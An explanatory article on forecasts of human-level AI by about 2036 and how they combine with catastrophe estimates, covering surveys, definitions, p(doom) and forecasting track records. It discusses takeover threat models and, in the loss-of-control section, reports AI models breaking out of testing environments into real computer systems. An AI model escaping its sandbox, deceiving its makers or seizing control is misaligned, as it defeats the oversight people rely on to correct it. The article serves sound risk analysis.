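# Forecasts of human-level AI within ten years, and how they enter estimates of catastrophic risk

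## The claim, its terms and the argument built on it

Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is AI that matches people at most or all cognitive tasks. Many researchers and heads of AI companies expect it within about ten years. Some of them also think that it could escape human control, or that people could use it to kill on a vast scale, and they put the chance of a catastrophe at 10%, 25% or higher. The forecast and the risk estimate are usually presented together in public, but they rest on different evidence, and a person can accept either without the other.

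On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, announced on the social network X that he was quitting the industry. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes his complaint that researchers at both companies see the hazards clearly but carry on because they believe a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Coxon called their safety work inadequate to the pressure around it, though he did not call it fake. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

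Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes three written statements about the risk. Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe "it could kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and gave his own estimate of the probability: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or users intend. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that AI could cause "extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", possibly within the next few years.

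Some sceptics took the posts for advertising, since both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and a warning that a product might end the world makes it sound powerful. This explanation is implausible for Coxon, who left two months before his equity would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It is more plausible for Hubinger, who kept his job. But their motives for publishing a number are poor evidence of whether it is right.

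Hubinger's claim has three parts: an outcome (AI kills all humans), a date (within ten years, so by September 2036) and a probability (above 10%). Coxon gave a date about four years away and no probability. Marks described a broader outcome, also without a probability. Reporters freely combined parts of these claims. For example, *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon* (Chen, 2026) joined Hubinger's probability to Coxon's date. Hubinger did not say when he expects the dangerous kind of AI to exist. Understanding why this omission matters requires knowing what forecasters mean by a timeline and by a conditional probability.

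### Timelines and conditional probabilities

A timeline is a probability distribution over the year in which somebody reaches a stated AI milestone. People tend to quote it as a single year, usually the median, by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have been reached. A timeline is short if at least half of its probability falls within the next ten years.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outdo people at every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who hears only the median date, 2047, will think of the event as distant and miss the 10% chance that it happens within about four years of the survey. For planning against a disaster, that 10% chance may matter more than the median.

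A combined forecast also hides differences between respondents. Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, and Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, then averaged the curves. The average could be the same whether everyone allows a small chance of early arrival or a few people are nearly sure of it.

Another common mistake is to treat the most likely single year as the median. Readers did this with *AI 2027*, a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to it explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication and that their medians were somewhat later. The two differ whenever a distribution has a long tail. Suppose a forecaster gives 20% to 2028, 10% to each of the next four years, and spreads the remaining 40% thinly over the following decades. The most likely year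 is 2028, but the median is 2031, when the cumulative probability reaches 50%.

Most published timelines are also conditional. Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, assumes in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. Anyone who thinks there is a real chance of a war or a negotiated pause should expect later dates than these forecasts give, even if they accept the rest of the reasoning.

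A conditional probability is the probability of one event on the assumption that another has happened. The most important one in this debate is the conditional risk, the probability of catastrophe given that human-level AI has arrived. Two forecasters can give the same overall risk while disagreeing about both the conditional risk and the chance that human-level AI arrives. Suppose both think that only human-level AI could cause the catastrophe they fear, and that any such catastrophe would follow soon after its arrival. One gives an 80% chance of arrival within ten years and a 15% conditional risk, while the other gives a 20% chance of arrival and a 60% conditional risk. Both estimate the overall risk at 12%, since 0.80 × 0.15 = 0.12 and 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.12. If a company unveiled human-level AI next spring, the first forecaster should move to 15% and the second to 60%.

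Hubinger's figure is a total of this kind, already discounted for the chance that nothing dangerous exists by 2036. His post doesn't settle how likely he thinks superintelligence is by then. If his fear depends on it, an even chance of its arrival would put his conditional risk above 20%, while near certainty could put it barely above 10%.

### What counts as human-level

Forecasters have used "human-level" to mean at least four thresholds, and the choice greatly affects the forecast date. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI-testing organisation METR, wrote in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

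The most demanding threshold is Grace and colleagues' definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The definition makes no exception for manual work. Respondents were told to ignore work in which being human is the whole point, such as jury service, and to consider what is feasible, even if nobody adopts it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, cites an older and much less demanding survey definition of HLMI as AI that can carry out most professions at least as well as a typical human.

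Grace and colleagues also asked when every occupation could be automated, which they called "full automation of labor". As defined, this is nearly the same event as HLMI, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, but the median date was 2116, some seventy years later than for HLMI. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest that respondents may have considered physical work when asked about occupations but not when asked about HLMI, or may have imagined employers actually adopting the machines despite the instruction to think about feasibility. Many respondents cannot have been answering the question as worded, which is a reason to be careful about quoting either date as what experts believe.

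A third group of forecasters considers only remote work, which the research group Epoch AI defines as work that a person can do entirely from home with a computer and an internet connection. They treat it separately because general-purpose robots have lagged behind software, so AI may take over much office work years before it can clean a house. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 debate, Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil each forecast when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their medians were 13, 4 and 40 years away, respectively. A shared definition therefore does not by itself produce agreement, even among people who have each spent at least hundreds of hours on the problem.

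Lifland and colleagues use a stricter version of the remote-work threshold called Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), meaning an AI that is better than the top human experts at virtually all tasks. They treat it as able to automate all white-collar work. In November 2026, the group's members gave it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

The narrowest thresholds cover only AI research or programming. Lifland and colleagues define a Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than keep a team of the world's best researchers without AI. All of them think it will more likely than not arrive during 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has a milestone for programming only, the Automated Coder, which is reached when an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers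 than stop using AI to write software.

Even "AI can do AI research" covers a range of abilities, in which Cotra distinguishes three levels by imagining what would happen if all the people left. At adequacy, the AIs would still make some progress by themselves, however slowly. At parity, a company would lose more by giving up its AIs than by giving up its people. At supremacy, people only get in the way, as a human partner now does for a strong chess program. In the same essay, Cotra thought that AI research was close to adequacy and guessed that parity might follow a couple of years later. Two forecasters who agree about everything that will happen could still give different years if one has adequacy in mind and the other supremacy.

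### A system that cannot fix a pipe

An AI might do AI research better than any person or team but be unable to do a plumber's job, because no robot it can operate is deft enough. It would pass the AI-research threshold but fail the "every task" and "every occupation" thresholds, since plumbing is both a task and an occupation. It might or might not pass the remote-work threshold. Plumbing is not remote work, but an AI that excels at AI research may still be unable to handle an insurance claim or calm an angry client by email.

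It is better to ask what this system could do to people than whether it counts as AGI, which is mostly a matter of taste. What it could do depends on which danger is being considered.

Cotra argued in a January 2026 issue of Planned Obsolescence that AIs would have to be self-sufficient before killing everyone, or "they would be taking themselves down with us". Without people, robots would have to do all the work that keeps AIs running, including repairing power stations, mining quartz, making silicon wafers, etching chips and plumbing. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that a self-sufficient population of AIs will exist by early 2036. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagrees and believes it might never happen. The need for self-sufficiency would restrain only an AI that wants to go on existing, not an AI indifferent to its own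 survival or a person using AI to design a plague.

An AI that seizes power and keeps people alive would have little need for physical skills such as plumbing, because it could rely on human labor, as rulers always have. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while still depending on people for key physical work. The abilities that matter for takeover are breaking into computers, planning, persuading and earning money. A person can do all of these remotely, so the remote-work threshold is the most relevant one.

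The AI-research threshold matters because a system that outdoes every human researcher might make takeoff, the period between roughly human-level AI and AI far beyond human ability, short. Cotra expects the AIs that come out of such a process to learn new skills, including the control of robots, from far less data than today's systems need. If that is right, AI's inability to fix a pipe is temporary. It is hard to say how long it would last, because somebody still has to build the robots, and better software does not by itself speed up factories.

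AI may not have to reach any of the four thresholds to be misused. Sarma and colleagues point out that it could become dangerous in cybersecurity, biological research or persuasion before it counts as AGI under any definition. For example, a system could guide a malicious amateur through making a virus even if it couldn't do a plumber's job and was only mediocre at AI research.

For jobs and the economy, the broad thresholds are the right ones, but they are not enough on their own. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability first exists, probably inside one company, when people use it widely, and when it visibly changes society. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The earliest date is the relevant one for dangers that a single system can cause from inside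 a laboratory, and the latest is the relevant one for unemployment.

### What counts as doom

The outcome is as loosely defined as the threshold. Researchers use p(doom), short for "probability of doom", to mean their best guess at the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some of them mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

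Extinction means that everyone dies. Hubinger was explicit about this.

Permanent disempowerment means that people lose control over their future and cannot get it back, whether they live on in misery or in comfort. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" the same week he joined the company's board. Chivers (2026) reported the remark under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, but Christiano's own wording is more careful. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, and that "most people could die" if that happens. He therefore treats the deaths as a possible result of losing control, and refers to most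 people rather than everyone. He had made a similar distinction in 2023. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI’s former top safety researcher says there’s a ‘10 to 20% chance’*, reported that his 10–20% estimate referred to an AI takeover with many or most people dead.

Some forecasters define a catastrophe by the number of deaths. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 contest in which experts and generalist forecasters tried to change each other's minds, an event counted as a catastrophe if it killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years. That is more than 800 million people, far more than died in either world war, but it would leave over seven billion alive.

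If everyone dies, then a tenth of humanity has died (unless it happens very slowly) and nobody is left to be in charge, so a consistent forecaster cannot give extinction a higher probability than mass death or disempowerment. Neither of those two implies the other. An engineered pandemic could kill a billion people and leave the survivors running their own affairs, while a takeover could end human control without killing anyone. A 10% chance of extinction is therefore a stronger claim than a 10% chance of disempowerment or of mass death.

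Published figures often blur this distinction. Grace and colleagues asked about outcomes as bad as human extinction, so a single answer covers both extinction and severe disempowerment. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which could cover all of these outcomes and perhaps many others. He and Hubinger could easily agree about the risks, even though one said 25% and the other "over 10%".

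Loss of control and misuse can both lead to these outcomes. Loss of control means that AI systems pursue ends their developers did not intend, in ways people can no longer correct. Misuse means that people deliberately use AI to cause mass harm or to seize power. Huamani recounts how, in the summer of 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their testing environments and got into real computer systems. The companies noticed, paused some evaluations and added monitoring. These incidents were milder than the loss of control people fear, because people could still correct what had gone wrong.

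### The argument

With the terms fixed, the reasoning behind a warning like Hubinger's runs roughly as follows.

1. Human-level AI is likely within ten years.
2. Such AI could escape human control.
3. People could misuse it on a vast scale.
4. An early arrival leaves too little time to prevent either.
5. So the risk of catastrophe in the coming decades is high.

Few people state all five. Lifland and colleagues give something close to a short version of (1), (2) and (4). They expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, judge that companies are not on track to align one, and fear that a company would then use a misaligned system to build that system's successors (recursive self-improvement). They conclude that companies urgently need to pause or substantially slow down.

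Premises (2) and (3) are alternatives, so a critic has to answer both. Someone who is sure that engineers will keep AI under control still has to address misuse, and good safeguards against terrorists would not stop a system that deceives its makers.

The word "could" in those two premises is too weak to support the word "high" in the conclusion. The argument needs an actual estimate of the conditional risk, and most people who give a high estimate rely on premise (4) to justify it. They think researchers might well solve alignment, and governments might well learn to contain misuse, if they had thirty years. Premise (4) is largely a claim about how fast researchers learn, how hard companies race and how long legislatures take, so better measurements of what AI can do will not settle it. Coxon's complaint about competition and Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet both bear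 on this premise.

The argument can also fail if the meaning of "human-level" changes between steps. Evidence that AI will soon do most AI research supports (1) on the narrowest threshold, while a scenario in which AI runs the power grid without people supports (2) on the broadest. The two can be combined only if the narrow ability leads quickly to the broad one, which people who expect a fast takeoff believe and others deny. The meaning of "catastrophe" in (5) can change in the same way, for example when evidence for a billion deaths is treated as evidence for extinction.

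A person can accept (1) and reject (5). Someone who gives human-level AI a 90% chance of arriving within ten years, and catastrophe a 1% chance if it does, ends up with a 0.9% risk from that source. They might still find 0.9% intolerable, but it is far from Hubinger's figure.

The reverse position is just as coherent, because "the coming decades" is a longer period than ten years. Suppose someone gives human-level AI a 20% chance within ten years and an 80% chance within forty, and holds the conditional risk at 25% throughout. That person rejects (1) and puts the risk at about 5% over the next ten years and 20% over forty. Someone who fears misuse most may not need (1), since an AI well short of human level might be able to help a small group make a pathogen.

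## Who forecasts human-level AI within ten years, and how such forecasts have fared

As of late 2026, the heads of several AI companies, and several groups that follow AI closely, expect human-level AI by about 2030. The largest surveys of researchers and other experts put it closer to 2050. The dates differ partly because the forecasts use different thresholds for human-level AI, and partly because people surveyed in 2023 had not seen most of what AI can now do. But much of the difference is disagreement, and the record of past forecasts offers some evidence about who is more likely to be right.

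### Surveys of AI researchers

The largest survey, which Grace and colleagues ran in October 2023, covered people who had published the year before in six leading AI conferences and journals. The median dates were 2047 for machines that beat people at every task (HLMI) and 2116 for the automation of every occupation, although these are nearly the same event.

The order of the questions is the best clue to the 69-year gap. Before estimating when all occupations could be automated, people who got the occupations question estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated and estimate a date for it, so they had a hard case fresh in their minds. The 1,714 people who answered the question about tasks did no such exercise, and they could easily have read "every task"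 as "tasks in general".

If this is the explanation, 2047 is too early, since the researchers would have named a later year had they thought about the hard cases. But thinking about those cases could also have made 2116 too late. Someone who pictures replacing a surgeon may think of hospitals, patients and licences, which affect adoption rather than feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make this mistake when they write that full automation "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". Grace and colleagues also point out that only the tasks question told people to assume no major disruption to science, though this seems unlikely to explain more than a small part of the 69-year gap.

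One cross-check supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents what fraction of the way to human level their own branch of AI had come since they joined it. Extending that rate gives a median of 19 more years, which is much closer to the 24 years from the tasks question than to the 93 years from the occupations question.

The form of the question also affected the answers considerably. Half of the respondents received fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named a year for each. The other half received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and named a probability for each. Both forms collect the same information, but respondents who named years put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who named probabilities put it 34 years away. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers. Many respondents had probably not worked out a view before taking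 the survey.

The median gives little information about the next ten years. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, interprets the same survey as giving a 25% chance of human-level AI by the early 2030s. Interpolating between that and the 50% point in 2047 suggests that AI researchers in 2023 saw roughly a one in three chance of it arriving by the end of 2036.

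A newer survey in the same series, AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, sums up the answers as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". But even these answers date from December 2024, a year before coding agents changed many people's minds.

### Expert panels and forecasting groups

A more recent source is the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (generalists with a record of accuracy on short-range questions). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results of the panel's eighth wave, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

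The definition of AGI was strict. A commercially available system would have to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job, for at most five times what the human costs. The institute asked when more than half of the panel will agree that such a system exists, so the forecasts include however long the panellists take to be convinced after it exists.

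The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100. If it does, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also said 80%, with a median year of 2047.

Because those dates assume that AGI arrives this century, they look earlier than what the experts really believe. The overall chance by 2050 is about 0.80 × 0.50 = 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.50 / 0.80 = 62.5%, which falls midway between the figures for 2050 and 2065, so around 2057. By 2039 the overall chance is about 0.80 × 0.25 = 20%, and by 2036 it is lower still. (Multiplying group medians is only approximately right, but the error should be small next to the disagreements here.)

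The same panellists also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours or more. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. Both groups therefore expect roughly twenty years to pass between AI that reaches this level and AI that the panel will call AGI. Much of the dispute over dates is about the length of this gap. People with short timelines expect it to be much shorter, often because they think AI that programs well will speed up the rest of AI research.

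Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, has one of the best-known running forecasts. In December 2026, its question *When will the first general AI system be devised* stood at 15 April 2030, with about 1,900 forecasters. To count, a system must, among other things, talk for two hours with judges who are trying to identify it as an AI without being found out, answer questions across many fields and handle objects with a robot. 80,000 Hours calls this definition too strict because it requires robotics, which lags behind software, and too lax because it does not require long independent projects or new scientific ideas. A system could therefore meet the definition and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

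In 2020 the median Metaculus forecast for human-level AI was about fifty years away. By early 2025 the median was 4 April 2030, with a quarter of the probability before October 2026 and another quarter after April 2038. By October 2025 the median on the question, which Barnett (2020) wrote, had moved to October 2033. By the middle of 2026 it was back to November 2030, about seven months later than in early 2025.

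Two groups of superforecasters have forecast AGI using the same definition. In 2022, before ChatGPT, a group of 33 gave AGI a 25% chance by 2048, according to 80,000 Hours. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team of especially successful forecasters who had studied AI much more closely, gave it about 28% by 2030. The groups had similar credentials and made their forecasts only about a year apart, so the difference of nearly two decades must come from ChatGPT's release, Samotsvety's greater knowledge of AI, or the kind of person who takes an interest in AI. Samotsvety had given later dates in 2022, which suggests that events explain at least some of the difference.

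Croxton (2026) reports in *‘I was seriously wrong’* that Sentinel, another forecasting group, also recently brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

### Company leaders and other individuals

The heads of AI companies give some of the earliest dates. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (late 2025), Ryan Greenblatt attributes this forecast to chief executive Dario Amodei and co-founder Jack Clark as well as to the company. Greenblatt knew of no other AI company with an official date. Clark went further in *Import AI 477* (October 2026), writing that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", meaning runaway technological change driven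 by machine intelligence.

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *‘It’s Soon’* (2026). By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI", a lower threshold, before 2028, as Digg reported in November 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a company goal rather than a median forecast.

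Several outsiders moved towards these dates during 2026. Wiblin (2026) recalls in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" and thought they needed another decade. Two months later, after trying newer ones, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Dwarkesh Patel, whose 2025 interviews had presented much of the case for later dates, now expects superintelligence by 2030. The AI Futures Project, whose members already had short timelines, shortened them again in November.

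Others still expect a long wait. Wiblin thinks fully automated AI research is plausible in 2028 but also sees a real chance that it takes until the mid-2030s, and he reports that some people in the industry put superintelligence 15 to 25 years away. Their case rests largely on doubts about how well AI will handle messy work. Companies train models most effectively where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics, and nobody has published good evidence on how far the resulting skill carries over to work that is hard to check. For example, the company Andon Labs put an AI manager in charge of a Stockholm café. The AI hired two baristas and arranged the electricity supply, but it also ordered 120 eggs that the café had no means of cooking, and the bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months.

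Another reason for long timelines is that AI may lack some ability that general intelligence requires, such as learning from few examples or having original ideas. The argument about original ideas has weakened since Wiblin recorded the episode in July, because AI has now solved hundreds of open mathematical problems. There is no comparable result yet for the café.

### Which forecasters deserve trust

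Company leaders see their next models before anyone else does, but they also have an incentive to predict dramatic progress, because it helps them attract investors, customers and recruits. Their past forecasts are better evidence of their accuracy than this incentive is. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with what happened over 18 months. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months took six to 18 months. If Hassabis's forecast of AGI in two to three years were stretched by the same factor of one to three, AGI would arrive in two to nine years, still within ten years. That factor might not apply, because small delays on nearly finished products are weak evidence about delays on something nobody has built.

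Their staff seem to share these expectations. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of Anthropic staff expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Over half of the staff, and 5% of American workers, expect AI to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. This makes it less likely that the leaders give early dates merely to promote their companies, since staff have little reason to do that when answering a survey. But people who expect AI to matter enormously are more likely to join Anthropic, and its staff do the kind of work AI is best at. Among staff, 59% say that AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. They could easily overestimate how soon AI can do everyone else's job.

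Academic researchers have less to gain from predicting an early date, and a survey of thousands of them avoids the worst of the selection bias. But many of them may have thought about the question only briefly. As 80,000 Hours notes, someone can publish for years on one kind of algorithm without considering how fast the whole field is moving, and the inconsistencies in the Grace survey are what one would expect from such respondents. Although their answers are poor evidence for any particular year, they are good evidence that early arrival is a respectable opinion among researchers.

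Superforecasters have the best records, but those records cover questions that resolve within months or a few years, often about politics. No one has a record of forecasting the arrival of a new kind of intelligence. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) raises the same problem for the AI systems that now equal or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, because no one knows how quickly their skill declines on other types of question. The superforecasters of 2022 had already wrongly forecast something much simpler, the growth of the computing power used in training.

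Forecasters do revise their views. The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists in 2025, and again nine months later, to rate AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale. On that scale, 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. The superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters were more sceptical at first, and their average rose about twice as much.

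Many groups have shortened their forecasts, but their methods are less independent than they look. Eli Lifland has been a leader of Samotsvety and also works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, and all the forecasters have seen the same models released. Their agreement therefore doesn't rule out that they have all overreacted to good coding agents. This weakens the argument by Sarma and colleagues that the consistency of the shift across independent methods makes it a stronger signal.

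For forecasts of the next two or three years, the company leaders' information is probably more useful than anyone else's, even after allowing for some optimism. Their knowledge of unreleased models helps less the further ahead they forecast, and no group has earned much authority on longer-range forecasts.

### The record since 1965

The best-known failed forecast came from Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research who later won the Nobel Prize in economics. In 1965 he wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, but in 1985 they could do very little of it.

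Simon's colleagues were more cautious. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, describe a 1972 poll that asked 67 British and American computer scientists when computers would show intelligence at an adult human level. Only 1% chose ten years and 17% chose twenty, while 19% chose fifty and 25% more than fifty. Respondents at a 2006 conference marking fifty years of AI were more pessimistic. Of the 123 people who answered, 41% thought machines would take more than fifty years to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41% thought they never would. Simon's forecast is therefore a poor guide to how often experts have promised too much.

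Müller and Bostrom ran a survey in 2012 and 2013 using the older and easier definition of high-level machine intelligence, which required only typical human performance in most professions. Of 549 people invited, 170 replied. The median estimates were 2022 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. Response rates ranged from 10% in a Greek professional association to 65% at conferences on artificial general intelligence. The conference participants were committed to the goal and supplied 72 of the replies. The 29 respondents from a list of the most-cited AI authors gave a median of 2050 for a 50% chance.

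Since nobody had built such a machine by 2022, the 10% date passed quietly, as a 10% date usually should. The 2040 median remains open. Later surveys by Grace and colleagues make it possible to follow how far away researchers have thought the milestone was:

| Survey | Respondents | 50% date, high-level machine intelligence | Years away | 50% date, all occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 (Müller and Bostrom) | 170 | 2040 | 27 | – |
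| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |

Müller and Bostrom remarked that AI predictions tend to cluster around 25 years ahead, regardless of when people are asked. Their own result and the 2023 result both fit this pattern. If people give this answer out of habit, we can infer little from a date in the 2040s except that they think human-level AI is possible and do not expect it soon. The 2016 and 2022 surveys do not fit the pattern, though they used the stricter definition.

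The forecast date moved by thirteen years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving by only one year over the previous six. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. The larger pool of respondents does not explain the change, because researchers from the four added venues held similar views to those from the original two. The form of the question does not explain it either, since the date also moved significantly among people who were asked to name years.

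But expectations about concrete tasks changed much less. For the 32 tasks in both surveys, the median date moved a year earlier on average, though it moved later for 11 of them. Researchers had also dated 18 of the tasks in 2016, and they now expect 15 of those later than they did then. So in 2016 they had been too optimistic about many specific abilities, at least in their own later judgement, while their date for general human-level AI hardly moved.

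AI researchers underestimated how soon AI would be able to program. When surveyed in 2022, they expected AI to write simple Python code around 2027, and a year later they said 2025. According to 80,000 Hours, AI could arguably do it in 2023 and certainly by 2024.

Since then, forecasts of measurable abilities have mostly been too low. Todd joined the LEAP panel in August 2025 and predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, more than most panellists expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, Todd's above-average forecast was 23% by the end of 2026, and AI reached 53% a year early. Superforecasters also expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the companies passed $100 billion that July.

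The LEAP panel's newer forecasts went out of date almost as fast. In the spring of 2026 the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year. Experts forecast 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed three weeks later, the testing organisation METR had measured an Anthropic model at 3.1 hours.

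Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who had predicted anything like the past year's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus had called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

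AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions about AI. By September 2026 five of them had come due, and only the prediction of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. In the other four, Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Elon Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Altman that agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Amodei that AI would write 90% of code. Prominent predictions are a biased sample, and a yes-or-no grade doesn't show how close a prediction came. Hinton's is many years late, while Amodei's was due in September 2025, and by mid-2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote 80% of the company's code.

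Measuring the pace of progress avoids this problem. *AI 2027*, the detailed story mentioned earlier, contained many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the story's pace, and they later raised that figure to about 75%. At that pace, a year of the story's events took about 16 months. The story was too fast, though by less than critics had thought, and Todd counts it among the most accurate forecasts of the period.

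### Powerful AI by early 2027

Greenblatt made Anthropic's forecast testable before its deadline. By Greenblatt's reading, powerful AI would be able to do virtually all AI research without people, virtually all remote scientific research at any given company in most fields, and most remote white-collar work. If AI clearly cannot do these things at the start of July 2027, the forecast was wrong. Anthropic had not given a probability, so Greenblatt assumed about 50%, and gave 6% as his own estimate.

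Assuming fairly smooth progress, Greenblatt then worked backwards from March 2027 to the progress Anthropic should expect before then. By March 2026, AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person a day. By June it would manage two weeks' work, by September many months' work, and by December it would have taken over research engineering altogether. The existing trend was much slower. It implied that by the end of 2026 AI would complete 16-hour tasks on METR's tests half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. Greenblatt thought that reaching powerful AI on Anthropic's schedule would probably take an algorithmic breakthrough of a kind that occurs about once a decade.

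By the summer of 2026, AI progress was ahead of Greenblatt's trend line but well behind Anthropic's schedule. Models reached three-hour tasks at 80% success in the spring, more than half a year ahead of the trend line, and in July Wiblin wrote that the best models often completed tasks of 12 to 24 hours. But Greenblatt halves METR's figures to estimate performance on real engineering inside an AI company. That gives 6 to 12 hours, while Anthropic's schedule called for two weeks.

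Parts of Amodei's description have come true anyway. For example, AI now proves unsolved mathematical theorems in quantity. The automation of AI research will probably determine how the forecast is judged. The AI Futures Project now expects it during 2027, and if that is right, Anthropic's forecast will have been wrong by months. Even then, Greenblatt's 6% would have been a reasonable answer to the question as put. It did not imply a distant date, since Greenblatt also thought that AI of this kind was more likely than not within ten years.

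### Whether to widen a forecast or move it

People have been wrong about AI in both directions, and the usual conclusion is that forecasters should be less certain and widen their distributions. Widening a forecast has a different effect from moving it. Suppose a forecaster's median is twenty years away, with a 10% chance of arrival within ten years and a 10% chance that it takes more than forty. Doubling the spread (on a logarithmic scale, which suits waiting times) keeps the median at twenty years and raises both of those chances to 26%. Moving the median to ten years with the original spread raises the chance of arrival within ten years to 50% and cuts the chance that it takes more than forty to about half a percent.

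Forecasters whose errors are as likely to be too early as too late should widen the range of dates they give. The Metaculus forecast has roughly followed this pattern of errors since early 2025, moving three and a half years later and then back. If the errors keep falling on the same side, forecasters should move the forecast itself. A forecaster who expects to shorten a timeline again next year should shorten it now, because that expectation is based on what they already know.

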